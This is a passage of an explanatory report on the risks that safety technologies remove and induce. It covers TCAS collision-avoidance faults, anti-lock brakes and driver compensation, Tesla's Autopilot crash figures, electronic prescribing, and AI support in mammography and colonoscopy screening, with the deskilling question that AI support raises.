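|---|---|
| Within five seconds and at the expected vertical speed | 13% |
| In the right direction, but too slow or too weak | 63% |
| In the opposite direction | 24% |

Some of the pilots who went the opposite way had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they could ignore the advisory, which controllers' procedures around Boston often allow in clear weather. The 24% therefore does not measure how often pilots disobey in dangerous encounters, but it does mean that a risk ratio of 1.61%, which assumes both crews respond exactly as designed, is close to a best case. EUROCONTROL found that European pilots did better in 2009, correctly following 55% of climb and descend advisories at lower altitudes and 65% at higher altitudes, but its definition of a correct response was looser and did not require pilots to respond within five seconds.

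If responses are slow enough, the risk ratio can rise above 1, meaning the aircraft would be safer without TCAS. Kuchar and Drumm simulated TCAS on Global Hawk, a military aircraft whose pilot is on the ground, and found that risk increased sharply when the response took more than 10 to 15 seconds.

### How often would the fault kill?

Zeitlin and colleagues published an estimate of how often the reversal fault would cause a collision. A large European airline had recorded two cases of the fault in 14 months, during about 423,000 flight hours, which is 4.7 cases per million hours. They put the chance that a case ends in a collision at 0.0046. Multiplying the two gives the collision rate:

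4.7 per million × 0.0046 ≈ 2.2 per 100 million flight hours

Aircraft flew about 12.5 million hours a year in European airspace, so Europe could expect 0.27 collisions a year, or roughly one every four years. The tolerable rate for a catastrophe caused by an equipment fault is one per billion flight hours, about a twentieth of the estimated collision rate.

With only two cases, the 95% confidence interval for the frequency of the fault is wide, from 0.57 to 17 cases per million flight hours. With the other figures unchanged, that range corresponds to anything from one collision every 30 years to one a year.

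The figure of 0.0046 is doubtful too. In eight known cases, the aircraft missed each other by an average of 223 feet vertically and 4,860 feet horizontally. EUROCONTROL's analysts drew a rectangle of that size and assumed that the aircraft were equally likely to pass anywhere inside it. The near-collision zone of 100 by 500 feet fills 4.6% of the rectangle, and one near collision in ten becomes a collision, which gives 0.0046.

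Kuchar, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *White Paper on SA01 Near Mid-Air Collision Risk Modeling*, pointed out that if misses are spread evenly over a rectangle, the average miss is at its centre. The rectangle should therefore have been twice as high and twice as wide, which cuts the chance of a collision to a quarter. American radar data also contained fewer very close horizontal misses than an even spread would produce, which roughly halves the chance again. Kuchar and colleagues concluded that the estimate was at least eight times too high for American airspace. The rectangle correction is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute, but the halving is less certain because the radar data came from close encounters in general, not from cases of the fault.

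The expected collision rate without TCAS also suggests that the estimate was too high. Kuchar and Drumm calculated that Europe would have a mid-air collision about every three years without the system. A fault that caused one every four years would have cancelled most of the system's benefit. That is hard to reconcile with the simulated risk ratio of 23%, which applies even when one crew in every encounter ignores TCAS.

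EUROCONTROL revised its estimate in 2010, after searching 3.4 million flight hours of British and French recordings and finding two more cases. Its estimate of the collision rate from the reversal fault fell to 7.2 per billion flight hours, a third of the earlier figure. Adding a separate fault in the wording of some advisories brought the total to 9.8 per billion, or one collision every 7.5 years, with a 95% range from 5 to 11 years. That was still about ten times the tolerable rate. But the new estimate used the disputed rectangle, and EUROCONTROL acknowledged that another method would give a result a quarter as high. Dividing the rate for the reversal fault alone by four gives 1.8 per billion, still above the tolerable rate, and dividing it by eight gives 0.9, just below. Lincoln Laboratory disputed the probability but agreed that the fault was a significant concern.

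### The repair in version 7.1

Version 7.1 of TCAS compares the aircraft's actual vertical movement with the advisory and, if the crew is not complying, bases its projection on that movement. It also no longer requires 100 feet of vertical separation before a reversal. With both changes, TCAS would have reversed its advisories at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority.

The repair cut near collisions by 46% in simulated encounters that were designed to trigger the fault and in which one crew complied promptly, but it also causes some. Kuchar and Drumm simulated encounters in which one crew ignored TCAS. Among those where the repair changed the separation, it prevented a near collision in 22% and caused one in 2%. Zeitlin and colleagues calculated that if more than about 99% of crews complied, the new reversal logic would cause slightly more near collisions than it prevented, though both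 numbers would be tiny. Compliance around Boston was far below that level.

The other fault that version 7.1 fixes came from an earlier safety improvement. Older units told crews to "Reduce climb, reduce climb", and some pilots understood this as an order to climb. Version 7.0 replaced it with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant moving towards level flight, but without specifying the direction. Several European airlines found that crews unintentionally did the opposite in close to 5% of cases. In 2003, an Airbus A320 over France was climbing at 3,300 feet per minute when TCAS instructed the crew to climb more slowly. The crew increased the climb rate to more than 6,000 feet per minute, and the aircraft passed 0.8 nautical miles from another A320, within 300 feet of its altitude.

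Version 7.1 says "Level off, level off" instead. Espindle and colleagues tested whether levelling off would bring aircraft into conflict with a third one in crowded airspace. They replayed real traffic around Boston and found no additional advisories involving third aircraft. EASA, the European regulator, rejected the idea that one type of cockpit display was causing the mistakes, because crews had made them with different displays. It gave this answer in *CRD to NPA 2010-03* (2010), its reply to comments on its proposal to make version 7.1 compulsory. FlightGlobal reported a forecast that the interval between collisions would rise from 3 to 12 years if the whole fleet had the new version, although the 3-year figure came from the same disputed method.

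Little of this improvement appears in the risk ratio for crews that obey the warnings, which fell only from 1.61% to 1.59%. The reversal fault matters when someone disobeys, and most of the improvement is in the induced risk for that case, which fell from 4.49% to 4.27%. An airline that compared only the ratios for crews that obey would have seen little reason to upgrade.

### ACAS X

TCAS still follows fixed rules and projects each aircraft along a single path. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), takes its advisories from tables that a computer calculated in advance. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* explains that the designers give the computer probabilities for things that may go wrong, including sensor errors and pilots who do not respond. The designers therefore no longer have to assume that every crew obeys. The computer then searches for the advisories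 that best balance safety against other aims, such as avoiding unnecessary alerts.

In simulations during its development, ACAS X cut collision risk by 59% compared with TCAS and also gave 59% fewer alerts. Its risk ratio relative to TCAS was therefore 0.41, whereas the ratios for TCAS are relative to having no warning system. Like advanced air bags, ACAS X was a risk-superior move because it improved both figures, while changing only the alert threshold would normally improve one at the expense of the other.

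*A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (van Beek, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared TCAS with the airliner version of the newer system, ACAS X, in a range of invented encounters. ACAS X generally had fewer near collisions but was more sensitive to how pilots behaved. Doubling the average delay before pilots acted roughly doubled the near collisions with ACAS X, and generally had less effect with TCAS.

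## Anti-lock brakes and partial automation: how drivers' behaviour offsets gains

An aircraft collision warning works only if pilots respond to it, and some car safety devices similarly depend on drivers. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) are a well-studied example. Hard braking can lock a car's wheels, so that they slide instead of turning. A car with locked front wheels goes straight ahead however the driver steers, and one with locked rear wheels can spin. When ABS senses that a wheel is about to lock, it releases and reapplies that wheel's brake many times a second. The wheels keep turning, so the driver can brake hard and still steer around an obstacle.

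Anti-lock brakes (ABS) work very well on test tracks. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes 494 straight-line emergency stops with four-wheel ABS switched on, and the vehicle did not swing sideways in any of them. With ABS off, some vehicles did on every surface. ABS typically shortened stops by 5% on dry concrete and by 14% on ordinary wet roads. It lengthened them by 28% on gravel, where stones pile up in front of locked wheels and stop the car sooner.

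### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

Kahane and Dang used American crash records from 1995 to 2007 to study how ABS performed on real roads. They calculated the ratio of crashes that brakes might affect to crashes that brakes could hardly affect, such as those in which a parked car was hit, and compared this ratio for the same models with and without ABS.

In an earlier NHTSA analysis of fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993, cars without ABS ran off the road in 431 crashes and collided with other vehicles on dry roads in 1,021, a ratio of 0.42. For cars with ABS, the numbers were 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.54, which is 28% higher.

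The table gives the later results for passenger cars, as the change in crashes with ABS.

| Type of crash | Fatal, all roads | Fatal, wet or icy roads | All crashes, all roads | All crashes, wet or icy roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car runs off the road | +9% | +34% | +1% | +13% |
| Car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | 0% | +8% | +8% |
| Driver at fault in a collision with another vehicle | −4% | −12% | −17% | −37% |
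| Total | −1% | +1% | −6% | −16% |

The risk ratio for ABS is about 0.99 for fatal crashes, with a margin of error from 0.96 to 1.02, and 0.94 for all crashes. ABS therefore shows no clear benefit if only deaths are counted, but it roughly pays for itself when damaged cars and minor injuries are included. Kahane and Dang estimate that each year it brings $6.0 billion to $7.6 billion in benefits and costs $6.5 billion.

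ABS also transferred risk between road users, though it had a near-zero effect on total deaths. A 1996 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found that cars with ABS were in more crashes that killed their own occupants and fewer that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other cars.

In many cases, investigators could tell from a person's injuries that an air bag had killed them. Crashes induced by ABS are much harder to explain because they closely resemble other crashes and show up only as an excess in the statistics.

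### The Munich taxis

One possible reason is that drivers with better brakes take more risks. In the early 1980s, German researchers tested this by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS. Random assignment mattered because riskier drivers may have been keener to buy ABS, which could explain the higher crash rates German insurers had recorded for cars with it.

According to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, a summary of the project, the researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour in 1985 and 1986. They were testing risk homeostasis, Gerald Wilde's theory that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to maintain it. If he is right, a device that leaves the target unchanged cannot reduce accidents for long.

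The taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents than those without, but the difference could be due to chance. In a review of such studies, the Flemish road safety research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) reports that drivers of the ABS taxis also went faster, took bends more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and more often forced someone to swerve or brake to avoid a collision.

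A forecast from older crash data had suggested that ABS would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes in Germany. Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, still thought that ABS had done some good in Munich. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), he notes that the crashes ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented. But another year of accident records showed no difference in severity.

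### How much safety do drivers give back?

The economist Sam Peltzman had made a similar argument in 1975. He reasoned that drivers value both safety and speed, so when a car becomes safer, they give up some of that safety to drive faster or more aggressively. To test this, he projected American death rates forward from the years before the 1960s safety standards, which covered seat belts, padded dashboards and energy-absorbing steering columns. He concluded that the standards had not reduced road deaths, because extra pedestrian deaths had offset the lives saved inside cars.

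Evans offers a simple formula for measuring such effects:

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × change expected if nobody alters their behaviour

If engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 10% and drivers do not change how they drive, f is 0 and deaths fall by 10%. If f is −0.4, deaths fall by 6%. Peltzman's result corresponds to an f of −1, where changes in driving cancel the entire gain. If f is below −1, deaths rise.

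The idea that drivers' behaviour cancels the whole safety gain has not held up as a general rule. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about whether a drug that prevents HIV encourages riskier sex, notes that later work proved Peltzman's results wrong. Crandall and Graham repeated his analysis in 1984 with data up to 1981 and found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved in cars. For seat-belt laws, Evans puts f between −0.1 and 0.2, since deaths fell about as much as the effectiveness of belts would predict.

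Partial offset is much easier to find than full offset. William Evans and John Graham studied American seat-belt laws in 1991 and found about 8% fewer deaths among car occupants. But in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. Only certain drivers may react this way. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, a study of Israeli police records, linked safety systems to speeding tickets only among drivers who also had parking tickets.

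The review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid describes four conditions, proposed by James Hedlund, that make compensation likely. Drivers must notice the device, it must affect them, they must have a reason to change their behaviour, and they must be free to do so. Hardly anyone knows about the steel beams inside car doors, so the beams don't lead people to drive faster. Drivers are much more likely to compensate for better brakes, because they feel the brakes at every stop.

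### Other explanations for the brake results

Outside Munich, the evidence that ABS changes driving is mixed. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* reports that taxis with ABS in Oslo followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without it. It found no link between ABS and speed, possibly because traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own speed. The drivers were not randomly assigned to taxis with or without ABS.

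Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent instrumented cars to 12 commuters for two months and disabled ABS for one of those months. They found no significant difference in speed, following distance, steering or overtaking. The method detected differences between younger and older drivers, but 12 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of ABS. The researchers told the drivers that they were testing recording equipment and never mentioned brakes. By Hedlund's reasoning, people who paid no attention to their brakes would not have compensated for them. The same may be true of many ordinary drivers. In a 1998 survey, 18% did not know whether their car had ABS.

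Drivers' compensation also explains the crash pattern poorly. If drivers were simply going faster, we would expect them to have killed more pedestrians, as Peltzman thought they did, but cars with ABS killed fewer.

Another theory is that ABS works as designed and the driver steers off the road. A frightened driver may brake hard while wrenching the steering wheel. If the front wheels lock, steering has no effect and the car hits whatever is ahead. ABS keeps the steering working, so the car misses the obstacle but may end up in a ditch. To test this, NHTSA's researchers had people follow a car around a track for about 15 minutes, then suddenly pushed a polystyrene car into their path. Drivers did brake and steer, sometimes too much, but few left the road, and ABS significantly reduced crashes on wet pavement.

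Misuse probably explains part of the early harm. Some drivers lifted their foot when ABS made the pedal vibrate, and others pumped the pedal as they had learned to do with ordinary brakes. After safety campaigns began in 1995, the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes fell from 28% to 9%. The increase was about the same in old and new cars, so better hardware is unlikely to account for the fall. Some people may not press the pedal hard enough to trigger ABS, and only 32% of NHTSA's drivers did so on the dry track. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found more accidents among older drivers of cars with ABS, even those who understood the system, and suggested that physical strength might be one reason.

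Some of the new harm occurs even when the driver with ABS makes no mistake. Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, reported that on wet roads ABS cut the risk of hitting the car ahead by 32% but raised the risk of being hit from behind by 30%. A car that stops in a shorter distance leaves the car behind it less room to stop. This harm should shrink as more cars have ABS.

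Kahane and Dang could not explain the remaining 9% increase. They suggest that hard braking on a wet road uses up most of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering can start a slide that ABS cannot stop. Electronic stability control can stop such a slide by braking individual wheels as it begins. It cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars that already had ABS, so the combined risk ratio for the two systems is 1.09 × 0.64, or about 0.70. Stability control therefore more than offset the increase, even though its cause was still unexplained. The United States required stability control on all new cars from September 2011.

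### Supervising a machine that rarely errs

Partial automation steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises and must be ready to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to watch the machine and deal with whatever it can't handle. Even a motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators also lose skills they seldom use, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong.

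Suppose, hypothetically, that a system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and an alert driver catches 99 out of 100, so the car crashes once every million miles. Engineers then reduce the errors to one every 100,000 miles. If the driver relaxes and catches only 9 out of 10, the car still crashes once every million miles. In Evans's formula, f is −1, even though the driver goes no faster than before.

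Drivers do seem to relax when they use partial automation. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's partial automation system, for a month. Between the first week and the last, there was a 64% drop in how often they ignored the first reminder to pay attention for so long that the warnings escalated. They had learned to respond in time to prevent escalation, but they weren't necessarily watching the road. That year IIHS also rated 14 such systems on their safeguards against inattention, and only one was rated acceptable.

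In 2024, IIHS and its data affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, also examined crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars. They found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that simpler features, such as automatic emergency braking, already prevented. These findings don't support selling partial automation as a safety device, though they also don't show that it causes harm.

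NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had analysed 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Investigators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. These counts show how the combination of driver and system fails, but we cannot calculate a risk ratio from them without the miles driven.

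Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them software with stronger warnings. The following April, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had continued to crash. In October 2025, the agency began investigating Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable system, after reports of cars running red lights and entering oncoming lanes.

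### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla's own figures look far better. Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, compared with one every 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it and an American average of one every 702,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures give a risk ratio of 0.11 against the average driver.

Road type alone could produce much of the gap, because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Suppose there are 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, and a system has no effect on either rate. If 90% of miles driven with the system are on motorways, there will be 0.65 crashes per million of those miles. If only 30% of miles driven without it are on motorways, there will be 1.55, and the system will appear to prevent 58% of crashes.

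The cars and drivers differ too. Teslas are newer than the average American car and have automatic emergency braking, and few of their owners are teenagers. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes most of the difference in vehicles, but drivers still decide when to switch the system on and may avoid it in bad weather or confusing traffic.

The definition of a crash also matters. Tesla counts crashes in which an air bag or similar restraint deploys, but NHTSA has noted that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an air bag deployment. Comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes would make its cars look more than five times as safe even if they were no safer.

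Tesla replies that its threshold captures nearly every crash at 12 mph or more, and that it counts crashes regardless of fault, including those in which the system switched off up to five seconds before impact. Since November 2025, it has also published separate figures for Full Self-Driving on motorways and on other roads, and for Teslas driven manually. These figures address much of the objection about road type and vehicle age, but not the one about when drivers choose to use the system.

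Even a comparison that corrected for all of this would measure the system and the driver together. When a driver prevents a crash by grabbing the wheel, the system's record improves, so the figures don't measure how safe the same software would be in a robotaxi with no driver.

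## Electronic prescribing and AI-assisted screening in medicine

Because drivers choose when to switch on partial automation, its crash record is hard to compare with their own. Medical researchers can randomly assign patients to a new technology, as a Swedish team did with AI that helps radiologists look for breast cancer. Hospitals mostly introduced electronic prescribing, an older technology, without randomized trials, and studies of its effect on deaths have reached opposite conclusions.

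### Errors that electronic prescribing removes and adds

A doctor who prescribes on paper relies on nurses and pharmacists to read the handwriting and notice a wrong dose. With electronic prescribing, the doctor selects the patient, drug and dose on a screen, and the software sends the order to the pharmacy. Nobody has to read handwriting, and the software can reject an order that lacks a dose. According to *Summary and Frequency of Barriers to Adoption of CPOE in the U.S*, electronic prescribing can also reduce wrong doses, duplicate prescriptions and orders for drugs the patient is allergic to.

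The best-known early test took place at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In *Effect of Computerized Physician Order Entry and a Team Intervention on Prevention of Serious Medication Errors*, Bates and colleagues (1998) counted errors on the same wards before and after the hospital introduced computerized order entry. They called an error serious if it injured a patient or could have done so. The table shows the number of serious errors per 1,000 patient-days that nobody caught in time.

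| Type of error | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured a patient | 4.69 | 3.88 | 0.83 |
| Could have injured a patient | 5.99 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Total | 10.7 | 4.86 | 0.45 |

Most of the 55% total drop that people usually quote was in errors that did no harm, and the 17% fall in actual injuries could be due to chance. Later evidence on injuries is stronger. In *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2014) pooled 16 hospital studies and found about half as many preventable drug injuries (a ratio of 0.47). They excluded studies of children.

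For *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, Koppel and colleagues (2005) looked for the new errors by surveying 261 junior doctors at an American teaching hospital, interviewing staff and watching them work. They identified 22 ways in which the hospital's system made errors more likely. A doctor might need up to 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs, and could easily order for the wrong patient. Some doctors assumed that the tablet sizes the pharmacy stocked were recommended doses. Reminders to renew antibiotics were still on the paper charts, where doctors working at a screen overlooked them.

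These findings don't contradict the Boston results. Koppel and colleagues asked how errors could happen and how often doctors noticed the risks, but they did not count injuries or compare the system with paper. Bates and colleagues counted old and new errors together, so their figure of 4.86 should already include the new ones. They may have missed some, though, because an order for the wrong patient can look normal on the chart.

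*Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* separates procedural errors, such as incomplete or unclear orders, from clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. On wards that adopted electronic prescribing, serious errors of both kinds combined fell from 0.25 to 0.14 per admission. Serious procedural errors fell the most, from 81 in 1,053 admissions to 3 in 629. Serious clinical errors fell much less, and that fall could be due to chance. The systems themselves contributed to about 35% of all remaining errors, serious or not, for example when a doctor picked the wrong line from a menu.

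*Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists' Activities, and the Emergency Department* describes alert fatigue, in which staff see so many warnings that they start to dismiss them unread. Adding a warning to catch one more dangerous order may therefore make the others less effective.

A few of the new errors may also be very serious. *Medication errors* (Shulman, Singer and colleagues, 2005) reports errors in 6.7% of handwritten prescriptions and 4.8% of electronic ones in a London intensive care unit, with the electronic rate falling as staff got used to the system. Yet three of the electronic prescriptions could have caused permanent harm or death if nurses had given the drugs. Three cases are too few to show that electronic prescribing makes grave errors more common, but they are a reason to record the severity of errors as well as their number.

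### Three children's hospitals

Three American children's hospitals installed software from the same company and reported very different effects on deaths.

| Hospital | Patients | Period before | Period after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred from other hospitals | 13 months | 5 months | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | Children in intensive care | 13 months | 13 months | 4.22% | 3.46% |
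| Stanford | Whole hospital | Nearly 7 years | 18 months | 1.01% | 0.72% |

The Pittsburgh figures come from *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han et al., 2005). Before the system was introduced, 39 of 1,394 children died. Afterwards 36 of 548 did, compared with about 15 expected at the old rate. In Seattle, *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro et al., 2006) found no significant change in mortality. At Stanford, *Decrease in Hospital-wide Mortality Rate* (Longhurst et al., 2010) estimated an adjusted 20% fall in deaths, with a margin of error from 1% to 40%, or about 36 fewer deaths in 18 months.

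The way Pittsburgh introduced the system could explain some of the harm. The whole hospital switched in six days. Intensive care staff had previously ordered drugs while a sick child was still on the way, but the new system did not accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Entering an order took a minute or two instead of a few seconds, which kept doctors away from the bedside. At about the same time, the hospital moved its drugs to a central pharmacy, so nurses could no longer get them from a nearby supply. For a child in shock, these delays could outweigh the benefit of a clearer prescription.

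In Seattle, intensive care staff helped prepare order sets, which group the orders for common situations in advance and save time in an emergency. Stanford switched later, in 2007, and could learn from both earlier reports. The risk ratio for electronic prescribing therefore depends on the software and on how a hospital installs it and organises work around it.

But comparing deaths before and after a change is a weak method, because other things that changed over the same period can also affect deaths. The five months in Pittsburgh ran from November to March, when children get more respiratory infections. Han and colleagues adjusted for how ill the children were and still found that the odds of death had roughly tripled, but such adjustments can't account for every difference. At Stanford, other safety programmes and improvements in care had years to take effect. Electronic prescribing would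 have had to prevent one in five of all deaths in the hospital to account for the whole decline, which seems unlikely.

A control group reduces the problem. Serious errors fell by 44% on the wards that adopted the two commercial systems, but also by 17% on wards that kept using paper. The 17% fall could be chance, but if it reflects a general improvement, the systems reduced serious errors by only about a third. Of the 16 studies that Nuckols and colleagues pooled, 13 were before-and-after comparisons.

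Before-and-after studies are more convincing when they measure something closely tied to the technology. Few other changes could have almost eliminated incomplete orders within months, but deaths have many causes. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)*, which reviews 20 trials of electronic prescribing for children, is consistent with this. Of the 15 trials that measured medication errors, 13 found a reduction, which was statistically significant in nine, and the other two found small increases that could be due to chance. Only one trial found a significant increase in deaths.

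### Mammography with fewer human readers

In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram, the X-ray image used to screen for breast cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could take over part of this work. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up about 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists looked at after their own reading.

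The two main ways screening can fail are missing a cancer and recalling a healthy woman for more tests, which is a false positive. Researchers estimate the misses by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. Collecting these data took two more years, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* in January 2026.

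| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The risk ratio for interval cancers was 0.88, but the confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not show that AI reduced them. It did rule out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance for accepting AI-supported reading.

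Randomisation lets researchers count old and new failures together, even failures that nobody anticipated. Random assignment made the two groups nearly identical, so a real difference between their totals must come from the way radiologists read the mammograms. A missed cancer counts against the AI group whether it was missed because the software gave it a low score, because the radiologist trusted that score, or because there was no second reader. The software failed to process the mammograms of 342 women in the AI group, who got standard reading instead, but the researchers still counted them in that group.

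Unlike the simulations of aircraft encounters, the trial cannot divide the 82 interval cancers into unresolved and induced risk. A second radiologist might have seen some of those cancers. Such misses might be more likely with lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found more cancers overall with AI, but they found 31 invasive lobular cancers with it and 40 without it. The difference in lobular cancers could be due to chance.

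A higher detection rate can also do harm. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group at screening, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating those would harm women for no benefit. Reassuringly, the AI group had no more of the least dangerous early growths than the standard group, but only longer follow-up can show how many of the 65 were of each kind.

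MASAI also tested only one AI product, in one part of Sweden with low recall rates and many experienced radiologists. When the software failed, two people could read the mammogram instead. A health service that used the 44% reduction in reading workload to employ fewer radiologists would have fewer people to read mammograms if an update disabled the software everywhere at once. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI support.

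### Colonoscopy when the AI is off

A fallback also depends on doctors keeping their skills. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of patients prevent more cancers, so hospitals use this share, the detection rate, as a measure of quality.

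*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, in random order.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
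| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points. The researchers suspect that doctors came to rely on the software and searched less carefully without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI helped them, and another in which people reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

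Someone who compared only the days with AI on and off would conclude that the software raised detection by 2.9 points. Yet doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had before it arrived, although that difference could be chance. If AI weakens the skills of the doctors who also treat the control group, then:

difference between groups = gain from AI + loss of unaided skill

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors find adenomas in 50% of patients before AI arrives. Later they find them in 55% of patients with AI, but in only 44% without it. A randomised trial at that point would show a gain of 11 points, although detection with AI is only 5 points above the original rate and detection without AI has fallen by 6. Even with sound randomisation, the trial's control group would no longer represent medicine before AI. Detection across the whole hospital would improve on the original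 rate only if doctors used AI in more than about 55% of colonoscopies.

MASAI has the same weakness in principle. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read for. If using AI had made them worse at reading without it, the standard group's results would have been worse and AI would have looked better than it was. There is no evidence that this happened, but comparing the two groups could not have revealed it.

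### Objections and later evidence

The Polish study is itself a before-and-after comparison, and a rise in workload between the two periods casts doubt on its result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busy doctors may have hurried, which would reduce detection with or without AI. The researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

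There are other reasons for caution. The fall was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as we would expect if those rates had been partly luck. Much of it came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change, and these are the adenomas most likely to become cancer. In reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues wrote that it was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

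Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested the idea differently in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the patients with at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
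|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors, and neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were then 7% lower than before AI, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range excludes a drop as large as the Polish study's central estimate of 31%, but a smaller drop is still possible.

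The two studies measured slightly different things. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. But a hospital whose AI breaks down for a day is more like the Polish case.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre where only half the rooms had AI, an arrangement closer to the Polish one. They found no decline over three years in detection without AI. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss. Together, these studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely among experienced doctors, but a modest or temporary one is still possible.

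A trial can protect its control group by randomising whole hospitals, so that the control doctors never use the AI. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) did this in the US veterans' health service, in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that did not, a gain of 4.9 points relative to the control group. Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 points from 20 earlier randomised trials. Weakened control groups in those trials could account for some of the difference between the two gains, but the veterans' doctors also started with high detection rates and did not always use the AI.

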